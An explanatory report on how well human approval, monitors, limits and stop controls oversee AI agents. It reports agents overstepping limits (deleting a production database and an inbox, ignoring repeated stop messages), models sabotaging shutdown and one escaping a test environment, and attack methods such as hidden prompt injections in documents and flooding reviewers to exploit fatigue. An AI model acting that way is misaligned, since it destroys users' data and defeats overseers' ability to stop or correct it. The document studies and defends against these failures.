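A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. A note from one supplier contains hidden instructions, which lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the email tool, and the auditor is an approved recipient, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

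A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. A cumulative violation becomes visible only when someone relates an action to earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fraudster who changed a supplier's telephone number on Monday and its bank account on Thursday.

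The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four approval screens. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests concerned email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement.

| Screen | What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
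| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The values in the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | The user's original restriction and all earlier events as well, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence view | The same facts as the full log, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The full log accounts for 22.5 of the 30.8 percentage points by which harmful approvals fell between the plain prompt and the consequence view. The further drop from the full log to the consequence view, from 39 harmful approvals out of 120 to 29, is uncertain. After adjustment, the consequence view was 7.9 points better, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Only 20 people used each screen, and the researchers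 did not register their analysis in advance. A company has good reason to show its reviewers the history of a request, but less reason to expect a particular layout to help.

The consequence view follows four design principles:

- **Restate the user's intent.** The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so that reviewers don't have to rely on memory.
- **Bind the review to the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from a separate recorder and not from the agent's description.
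- **Compose the consequence.** One statement connects the request with its history. In the example, it tells the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It doesn't call this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction.
- **Keep every claim checkable.** The statement links to the recorded events behind it, and missing evidence appears as missing.

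For Thursday's bank-detail change, such a screen might read, "An email changed this supplier's telephone number three days ago. The number on file is the new one." A clerk who read that would probably call the old number. But the consequence view didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests of this kind whether they saw the log or the consequence view, perhaps because one sentence can't explain a long chain.

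Suppose, as before, that two forgeries a month reach the company's reviewer and each success costs €20,000. At the rates in the table, the expected monthly loss is €22,000 with the plain prompt, €13,000 with the log and €9,680 with the consequence view. The company would lose €20,000 under its old rule of ignoring emailed changes, so a reviewer using the plain prompt would leave it worse off than no reviewer.

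The rates may not carry over to the company, though, because half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, while only two of the roughly 210 bank-detail changes the company handles each month are forged. A reviewer who refused 14.2% of the legitimate changes, as participants with the consequence view did, would refuse about 30 honest suppliers a month while catching one or two forgeries. After a month of complaints, that reviewer would probably start approving requests more readily. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

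### The software behind the screen

A consequence statement also needs software that can work out the consequence. Hossain and colleagues' monitor does this by tracking ancestry. If the agent makes a file z′ from the inputs z₁ to zₖ, then

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

where L is the set of sources from which a file descends. The new file inherits the ancestry of everything that went into it, even if the agent copied only part of an input. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the ancestry and the destination with the user's restriction and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation, or unknown.

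In a test on 120 violating actions, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alerts on 120 legitimate actions. When the monitor could also block violations and unknowns by itself, the number of attack runs in which a forbidden effect occurred fell from 52 of 120 to six for an agent built on a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104.

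Software that keeps no record of earlier events detects cumulative violations no better than a reviewer with a plain prompt. The full monitor detected 86.2% of them, compared with 60.0% without the links between files and 20.0% without any accumulated record. The monitor also depends on complete records. When the researchers removed part of the record, detection fell to 63.8%, and blocking every unknown let the agent finish only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks.

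These were scripted attacks on test systems, so the monitor's lead over the human reviewers may shrink in a real company. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software block the clear violations and people decide the unknowns. That arrangement suits the payments company, whose records of suppliers' phone calls will always be less complete than its records of payments. But the reviewers would rely on the monitor's statements. A wrong but confidently worded statement could itself cause automation bias, and nobody has yet tested whether reviewers would notice the error.

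### Rules that people set in advance

People might make better decisions before the agent makes its request, when they are calm and have no task to finish. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

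One group of 34 participants approved or denied every action. For a second group of 44, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The 35 people in the third group first chose a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

The standing rules gave the weakest protection. People who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, those with the AI model blocked 53.9%, and those with standing rules blocked 39.6%. After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of each action (95% interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked less than the AI model, but that difference was no longer reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

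The reason is that people mostly chose "ask" rules, which leave the decision to the user when the action comes up. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten were "allow". Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions put to them, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action.

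It is unclear why they were so lenient. Having set some rules may have reassured them, but the two groups did not judge quite the same requests, because the rule-setters saw only those that their own rules sent back. Indifference seems an incomplete explanation, since participants were asked to approve 56 overreaching actions that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

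Every attempt to read private information that day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing legitimate, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category. Standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably shorten the total time, including the time spent setting them.

Yan recruited some of the rule group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. A more serious limit is that the day took about 11 minutes and involved no real money. The four categories were also very broad. "Spending money" covered both the airport ride the user had requested and a lounge pass the user had not requested.

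The experiment is evidence against vague rules but not against firm ones. With firm rules such as an hourly cap of €50,000 or "never creates a new supplier", nobody has to choose again when they are tempted. The payments company should assume that a reviewer may well approve any action its oversight document marks "ask". It also shouldn't rely on reviewers' sense of control, because participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

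Rules about consequences also depend on software that sorts tools correctly, such as the classifier that Yan tested. On 100 previously unseen tools, its full set of action labels matched the human annotators' for 69.0%, and its main label was acceptable for 90.0%. Across all 120 tools, the full set was right for 72.5%, compared with 43.3% for software that searched for words such as "delete".

The errors sometimes varied between runs. When Yan had the model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs, while ten clear-cut tools always kept the same labels. A "never delete" rule could therefore stop an ambiguous tool on one run and miss it on another. Participants in the main experiment did not face this problem, because a researcher had checked and fixed the labels beforehand. A real product would be exposed to both the software's mistakes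 and the users' leniency.

### Faster checks and false confidence

Better displays can make reviewers faster and more confident without making them much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, one task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

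The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the list took them longer. Each display came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. Several participants who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

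The third study compared the agent's full record alone with the same record plus the list of requirements and assumptions. Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with the list and 73% without it. When they caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the list and 271 without it (Hedges' g = −0.65, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation). But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the list, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 without it (g = 0.85).

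With only 12 people, all of these estimates are imprecise. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for false confidence only just excludes it. Still, the apparent rise in false confidence is worrying, because a confident reviewer has little reason to ask a colleague. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent classed as met, even when it was wrong, and the researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence.

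People also tend to check what is easy to check. Several participants verified the agent's arithmetic but missed errors elsewhere. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran only generic checks, so they felt confident while missing hidden defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examines 71 attempts at tasks with such defects. One task involved faulty refund logic, which might not have shown up when rerunning the example supplied with the task. Some participants failed even after seeing evidence of a defect, but their oversight improved in a second round, so practice may help.

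An accounts clerk who checks an invoice only by adding up its lines can miss a forgery, because a competent forger gets the total right. The approval screen should therefore list a check that could expose the fraud, such as calling the supplier on a number that was on file before the invoice arrived.

### When the agent misleads its reviewer

Reviewers usually get at least some of their information from the agent, which is dangerous if an attacker controls the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this with 303 people recruited online. Each participant completed three of nine realistic tasks with an agent that the researchers had manipulated. In one task, hidden text in a CV made the agent recommend the wrong job candidate.

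Participants received one of three kinds of warning. With a single warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something odd. That rose to 20.0% with a reminder beside every response and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work whenever the output was suspicious. Only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Technical experts did no better than other users. With the single warning at the start, 6.8% of experts noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others.

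Li and colleagues asked people afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual and did not ask them to approve or deny an action, so these figures are not unsafe approval rates. A reviewer whose whole job is to look for fraud should also do better than someone trying to choose a job candidate. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The order of the three warnings is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

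Interruptions helped most when people could easily check the answer. The alert raised the share who noticed a problem from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter, but only from 7.9% to 15% for a travel booking, which took more work to verify. But people who saw an alert and still missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-made system. A payments screen that shows "possible fraud" but offers no quick way to check might therefore do some harm.

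### What happens after the fiftieth request

In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a third of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permission requests said that they had become less careful over time. When asked how they handled requests, 47.7% said that they read them carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

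They were more careful with some requests than others, and more than three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is the survey's best argument for requiring approval only for risky actions. But all these figures are self-reported, and they probably understate carelessness because people seldom exaggerate their own. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver a piece of work described generating, testing and releasing it without reading anything.

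Testers in Anthropic's test showed a similar decline. They caught 13.6% of planted commands on average, but according to Hyrax's account of the test, they caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some users avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to file damage in 105 of 290 reports.

The largest body of field data comes from open-source software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, with 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth. The proposed changes did not get smaller. Approvals of code written by people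 fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. Developers updated all four main agents during 2025, so the later code may have deserved more approvals. Better code could also explain the drop in comments, because reviewers have less to write when they find nothing wrong. The study shows that experienced reviewers approve more and comment less, but it can't show that they let more bad code through.

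Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns fatigue into a formula:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r(ℓ) is the chance that the reviewer judges request number ℓ correctly. C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before their attention declines. Each request beyond C lowers reliability by s, which Turan sets at 0.02, until reliability reaches a floor, r_min, of 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 judges every request correctly up to the 25th, is 90% reliable at the 30th, and is 20% reliable from the 65th onward.

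The formula shows how extra requests make a forgery harder to catch. If one forgery is equally likely to arrive at any point in the day, this reviewer catches it 99% of the time among the payments company's 30 requests, but 29% of the time among 400. The company earlier considered sending a reviewer 19 randomly chosen small payments a day to guard against small frauds. If the same reviewer checked them, the total would rise to 49 requests, and the chance of catching a forged bank-detail change, the worst fraud, would fall from 99% to 88%. Having a second person do the random checks would avoid this.

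Turan ran the model on 125 possible coding-agent actions that an AI system had scored for risk. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. An attacker can exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests. When the software referred 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless requests were enough to give a malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it referred 26%, the attacker had to send about 100 before the attack worked.

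Turan chose the formula's values instead of measuring them in real people, and the conclusion that too much review is harmful follows from assuming that reviewers tire. The decline in Anthropic's test supports the formula's general shape, but its testers began at about 17% rather than 100%, so the 99% above is far too optimistic. The formula also omits recovery. If a break restores a reviewer's attention, splitting the 30 requests into two or three sittings would keep every sitting below capacity.

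Turan excludes banking fraud from the framework for another reason. A company eventually learns whether a payment was fraudulent, so it can compare how accurately people and software detect fraud and use whichever is better. The payments company should do that where it can, though a tired clerk will miss forgeries whether or not the company later learns of them.

### Would a second reviewer help?

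If one reviewer misses 24.2% of harmful requests, the rate with the consequence view, two reviewers might seem to miss only 0.242 × 0.242, or 5.9%. But this is correct only if their errors are independent, so that the first reviewer's mistake makes the second's no more likely. More generally, for two reviewers who each miss a share p,

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, they jointly miss 11.4%. With 0.5 it is 15.0%, and with 1 the second reviewer adds nothing and the figure stays at 24.2%.

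Reviewers' errors are rarely independent, because nearly everyone wrongly approves certain requests. In Yan's experiment, 88% of the people who judged every action approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post about the trip. On average, they approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions. If two reviewers each approved actions at that rate independently, both would approve 16.3% of them. Squaring the approval rate for each action and then averaging gives 20.3%. The four-point difference arises only because people approve some actions much more often than others, and it doesn't account for anything else the two reviewers have in common.

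Two reviewers at the same company are likely to miss the same things, because they look at the same screen, had the same training, and are both tired on Friday afternoon. Two clerks who call the fraudster's telephone number will both hear the same lie. Each reviewer may also rely on the other, which makes each more likely to miss a harmful action.

The remedy is to give the two clerks different evidence. One could compare the documents while the other calls the phone number from 90 days ago. A forger would then have to defeat two checks, and the lower figure would be more realistic.

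Adding a second reviewer also means that more legitimate requests are refused. With the consequence view, one reviewer approved 85.8% of them. If both reviewers must approve and their errors are independent, the approval rate falls to 73.6%. Of the 20 large payments a day, about five would be wrongly refused instead of three. The company would do better to reserve double review for payments above €50,000 and for changes to the bank details of its largest suppliers.

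### Evidence that would settle the question

The experiments used volunteers, online participants or technology workers, none of whom risked losing a job over a missed forgery. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes the whole field because most work is either conceptual or relies on controlled and mostly artificial tasks. Yu and colleagues studied reviewers doing real work, but had no record of which code was bad.

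A convincing study would combine the two. It would follow professional reviewers, such as accounts clerks, for several months as they handled ordinary requests. Harmful requests would be rare, perhaps one in 200, and the researchers would know which they were. They would assign screens and daily workloads at random, so that better reviewers didn't end up with better screens. Zhu and Cai want such evaluations to cover detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental load and recovery. The study should also measure how often reviewers approve legitimate requests, since a reviewer could achieve an unsafe approval rate of zero by refusing everything.

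If clerks with a full history and 30 requests a day still caught three-quarters of the forgeries after six months, sceptics would have to accept approval as a real safeguard for that kind of work. Supporters would have to treat it as a minor addition to software limits if the clerks caught only 14%. A steep fall in the catch rate between 30 and 100 requests a day would confirm Turan's account and give companies a measured review capacity to plan with.

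The comparison also needs a group without reviewers. Green objects that companies allow an agent to do more because a person is watching, and counting caught forgeries cannot test that. Researchers would have to compare total losses in departments with and without human approval, including losses from actions that managers delegated only because they expected someone to check them.

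## Do limits and stop commands hold in operation?

The experiments on reviewers do not cover an oversight document's action limits or stop controls. Evidence on those comes from publicly reported accidents and a few tests in which researchers interrupt a working agent.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, asked OpenClaw to go through her email. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. According to posts that Willison reproduces, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". She later paraphrased this instruction as "Confirm before acting". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that the same request had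 worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

Yue's screenshot of the chat shows that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended its processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central.

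Yue thought that her large inbox had triggered compaction and that this had removed her instruction. In compaction, the software replaces older material with a summary when a session outgrows the amount of text the model can read at once. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a photograph at lower quality. Her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but said she might have missed one. The public accounts all rely on her posts, and PC Gamer (2026) raised the possibility that the episode was not real.

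OpenClaw had a stop command. PC Gamer quotes a reply telling Yue that "stop" would have aborted the run, but she never sent that word on its own. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that stop the agent in version 2026.2.24. OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists all three phrases she typed.

A stop phrase still has to be the whole message. If a user writes "Stop, that's my real inbox", the model gets it as ordinary text. Under the default setting in OpenClaw's later documentation, the model receives such text only after the current tool calls finish. The FAQ also tells users to end a background process by asking the agent to run the command that kills it, so this part of the stop depends on the agent's cooperation. The payments company's stop button has neither weakness, because the clerk doesn't need to know a phrase and the payment service refuses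 the agent's requests whatever the model does.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking management software for car-rental firms. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that a login did not match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data.

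The agent needed an access token for this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data. A single request erased the database in nine seconds, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

The command ran even though the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. He calls this a confession, but a model writes such an explanation afterwards, from a record that its user can also read, so it is weak evidence of the cause and less useful than the fact that the command ran despite the rule.

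Railway agrees with most of this. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the token gave access to the whole account and that Railway's API carried out the deletion at once, with no way to undo it. People who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed and that the token creation process made the broadest the easiest to get.

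Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported no similar statement from Cursor or Anthropic. The recovery came too late for that Saturday, when the rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

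No supervisor could have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds. In the earlier example, the payments company needed 14 minutes to stop its agent, and even an excellent clerk would need one or two. A delay before the deletion takes effect protects the data without requiring anyone to react quickly. In the same way, holding each payment for 20 minutes would protect the company's money.

### An outage that Amazon blames on access controls

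In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, suffered an interruption that the Financial Times later linked to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper's sources said Kiro had chosen to delete and re-create the environment it was working in. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the interruption lasted 13 hours and quotes a source who said engineers had let the agent work "without intervention".

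Amazon disputed this in a statement that TechTarget dates to 20 February 2026. It attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track costs, in one of 39 regions, and no customer enquired about it. AWS told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

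Amazon is probably right that the role's permissions were too broad, but the agent could still be at fault, because broad permissions only make a bad deletion possible and someone or something still has to choose to delete. Amazon's statement doesn't describe what Kiro did, so outsiders can't judge whether a competent engineer would have done the same. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, but The Stack observed that the company had not said who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

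### Failures of the model, the permissions and the organisation

| Accident | Action limit | Human approval | Stop control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Missing: the agent could delete mail | Present only as a request in the chat, which no software enforced | Present, but it needed exact words; ending the processes took several minutes |
| PocketOS | Missing: the token allowed any deletion | Present as a written rule, but unenforced; Railway asked for no confirmation | Too slow: the deletion took nine seconds |
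| AWS | Present but too broad | On by default, according to AWS; peer review was not mandatory | Not public |

Chen and colleagues distinguish where an agent's failure becomes visible from the earlier stage that made it possible. At PocketOS, the failure became visible when the agent ran the command. The model had already made a bad choice, since deleting a volume does not fix a mismatched login. The token's permissions were too broad, giving an agent working on test systems power over live ones. The organisations had also failed, because PocketOS stored a token without knowing what it allowed and Railway kept backups beside the data they were meant to protect.

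Either the right permissions or a model that didn't make the mistake would have prevented the harm at PocketOS, so Crane, Railway and the model's critics can all point to a real cause. The permissions are better to fix first, because PocketOS can replace a token in an afternoon but has to wait for its provider to improve the model. A narrower token also protects against mistakes that nobody has seen yet.

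When a payments agent confuses two suppliers with similar names, narrower permissions would not help, because the agent needs permission to pay both. This is a failure of the model, and the company depends on supervisors or a better model to deal with it. If a manager gives the agent a second bank login and forgets about it, the organisation has failed, even if the agent never uses the login.

### What 290 reports of file damage reveal

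*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* looks for such causes on a larger scale, using 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent products. Users filed 205 of them as issues on GitHub, and the rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and a US government database of security flaws (11). The researchers labelled 100 by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

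Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 identify a weakness not shown to have caused harm. Among the incidents and attacks with known outcomes, 40% involved data the user could not fully recover. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent continued as if nothing had happened.

A report can have more than one cause. The model contributed to 168, the software around the model to 218, and user review to 105, which adds up to about 1.7 causes per report. The details matter more than these totals:

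- **Lost instructions.** In 28 reports, the software had dropped a user's instruction from a long session, as Yue believes happened to hers. The researchers note that a better model can't follow an instruction it no longer has.
- **Ways around a limit.** In 77 reports, the product controlled its built-in tools for reading and writing files, but the agent could do the same things by typing a command. PocketOS's agent also used a typed command to reach Railway.
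- **Filters that read the wrong thing.** In 52 reports, the software judged a command by its wording instead of its effect. A filter that blocks the usual command for deleting files does nothing about the many other ways to delete them.
- **Reviews that never happened.** In 80 of the 105 reports that involved user review, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't explain what the command would do.

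The 105 cases are therefore better evidence about people who turn approval off than about reviewers who misjudge a request. Strict limits can also lead people to turn protections off. One user disabled Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

None of these figures is a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times the agents worked without trouble. Claude Code's 97 reports would amount to about one per 100,000 sessions if they came from 10 million sessions, or about one per 10 million if they came from a billion. Claude Code has about three times as many reports as Google's Gemini (32), but it could still be the safer product if people use it far more.

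The way people report problems also skews which causes appear. Users mostly file GitHub issues to get a product's developers to change the software, so a collection that is 71% GitHub issues will contain many complaints about software. People can't report a secret that leaked without their noticing, and few will write about a limit that worked, so the limits that appear in such a collection have usually failed or got in somebody's way. The payments company can use the collection as a good list of problems to test for, but not to estimate how likely each one is.

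The researchers also built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less. These are small tests by the system's own designers, but they support Railway's decision to delay deletions. Delaying changes can't undo a password leak, so YoloFS asks for permission before an agent reads sensitive files.

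### Can people interrupt a working agent?

A few researchers have measured what Yue discovered by accident. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents the harmless task of checking a server's health and told them to halt after their first or second command. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 trials. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the job.

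Where the halt appeared affected only whether the agents mentioned it. They mentioned it in all 20 trials when it was a message in the conversation, usually after finishing the task, but never when it was part of the server's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, stopped in 16 of 20 trials even though its halt was in the server's output.

Ignoring a stop command in a server's output is partly desirable, because an agent that obeys any text it reads is easy to attack. That reason doesn't justify ignoring the same command in the conversation. Agents complied more often before they had started work. When a server's welcome message told automated visitors to leave, four models left in 66 of 80 trials.

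Munirathinam then put software around the agent that ended its run as soon as a halt appeared. This stopped six models in all 120 trials. When the same models were only asked to stop, they did so in 28 of 120 trials and took 195 further actions. Gemini stopped every time, but none of the other five, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, stopped more than five times in 20. Munirathinam acknowledges that the software's 120 out of 120 was guaranteed by design, because it ends the run whatever the model does. The trials show that the mechanism worked with six models, but not that it would stop a process outside the software's control.

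Most of these models are old, and newer ones may obey more often. Munirathinam describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several models sabotaged a shutdown to finish a task, in up to 97% of trials even when told to allow it. Models seem to resist shutdown less during ordinary work. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations in which resisting shutdown was among the least frequent motives for misbehaviour, at roughly 16%. A stop enforced by the payment service doesn't depend on how often models resist.

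People often want to redirect an agent rather than stop it, and then the model has to act on the new instruction. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted six models during 165 web tasks on sites such as an online shop and a discussion forum, usually 60% of the way through. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 44%, and the weakest model, Mistral Large 3, 23%. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the interruption, and after that the agents seldom recovered.

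These percentages reflect both the difficulty of the tasks and the difficulty of changing course. The comparison runs never received the new requirement, so they don't show how many tasks an agent would have completed had it known the requirement from the start. Opus met the final goal in 91 of the 165 tasks with the update and would have met it in only 22 without it, so it clearly used the new information. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025), an earlier study of models' reasoning, also found that models that do well on uninterrupted tasks do not necessarily do well on interrupted ones. A clerk who tells the payments agent to skip one supplier should therefore also put a hold on that supplier in the payment service.

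The software that carries out a stop can itself be faulty. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, lists 30 rules for such software and checks them on Crewroom, a program he built himself. Eleven held, 14 failed and five went untested. The rule on stopping failed, even though its central requirement, that no new tool call starts after the user presses Stop, had passed an earlier test. Nobody else has checked his ratings, but a developer has little reason to exaggerate the faults of his own product. He also lists a fault that a payments company should look for, in which a command keeps running after the software has discarded the model reply that started it.

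### Would enforced limits prevent most serious accidents?

Narrower access would probably have prevented all three accidents. Yue wanted only suggestions, so her agent needed to read her email but not delete it. PocketOS needed a token that could only change web domains, and AWS blames a role that was too broad. But limits work best against accidents like sudden deletions, which also make the news. If a supplier overcharges by €9,000 a week without breaching any limit, the loss may never appear in an accident report. Limits can also fail to contain an agent, as when OpenAI's agent left its test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

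A convincing answer would need records from many organisations, covering every agent session and not only those that went wrong. The organisations would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious accident, such as a financial loss above a set amount or a permanent loss of data. Randomly chosen agents would get enforced limits first. The others would keep their existing protections until they got the limits too, since no company should remove its safeguards for an experiment.

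The study would have to be large. If an agent without the new limits has a serious accident once in 10,000 working days, then over 400,000 working days in each group there would be about 40 accidents without the limits, and about 20 with them if they prevented half. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. At 250 working days a year, this requires 1,600 agents in each group for a year. With a tenth as many agents, the comparison would be between about four accidents and two, a difference that chance could easily produce. No single accounts department can run a study this large, but a large provider, an insurer or a regulator could combine records from many departments.

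The records should include the actions that the limits blocked and what the agent did next. Blocking a deletion prevents an accident only if the deletion wasn't legitimate and the agent doesn't delete the same file another way. People who don't know which limits applied should judge whether each block prevented an accident. They should also sort the accidents that still happened into those that got around a limit and those that stayed within it. If most got around a limit, companies should enforce their limits more thoroughly. Otherwise, tighter enforcement would achieve little, and the money would be better spent on supervision.

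## How to test whether oversight works

An accounts department can test its own limits, reviewers and stop button, even though it can't run a study with 1,600 agents in each group. The payments company only needs to know whether its own three clerks miss too many forgeries, not how often reviewers in general miss them. It has to keep checking, because a control that worked on launch day may not work a year later. The OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, describes assurance as evidence that an AI system's controls "continue to operate effectively".

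### From a claim to a test

Each claim in the oversight document needs a measure, a pass mark, a tester and a consequence for failure. The company should set the pass mark before the test. If it waits until the clerks have caught 17 out of 20 forgeries, somebody will argue that 85% was always the target. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, calls for a written test plan that covers the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and for senior managers to see the results.

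The tester should not have built the system or run the accounts team, since both groups have reasons to want it to pass. The OCC suggests more independent validation where an agent's failure would do more damage. It notes that a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

| Claim | Test | Pass mark | Tester | If the test fails |
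|---|---|---|---|---|
| The caps hold | Attempted breaches in a safe copy | No breach succeeds | An outside security firm | The agent can't release payments until someone repairs the cap |
| Reviewers catch forged bank details | Seeded tests | No misses in 59 requests | Internal audit | The agent stops handling bank-detail changes |
| Staff can stop the agent in time | Unannounced stop drills | Every drill ends within 30 minutes of the first fault | Internal audit | Every payment waits 20 minutes before release |
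| The company can restore its records | A restoration exercise | Every invoice paid once, within four hours | The IT team of another department | The agent stays off after any stop until a person has checked every record |

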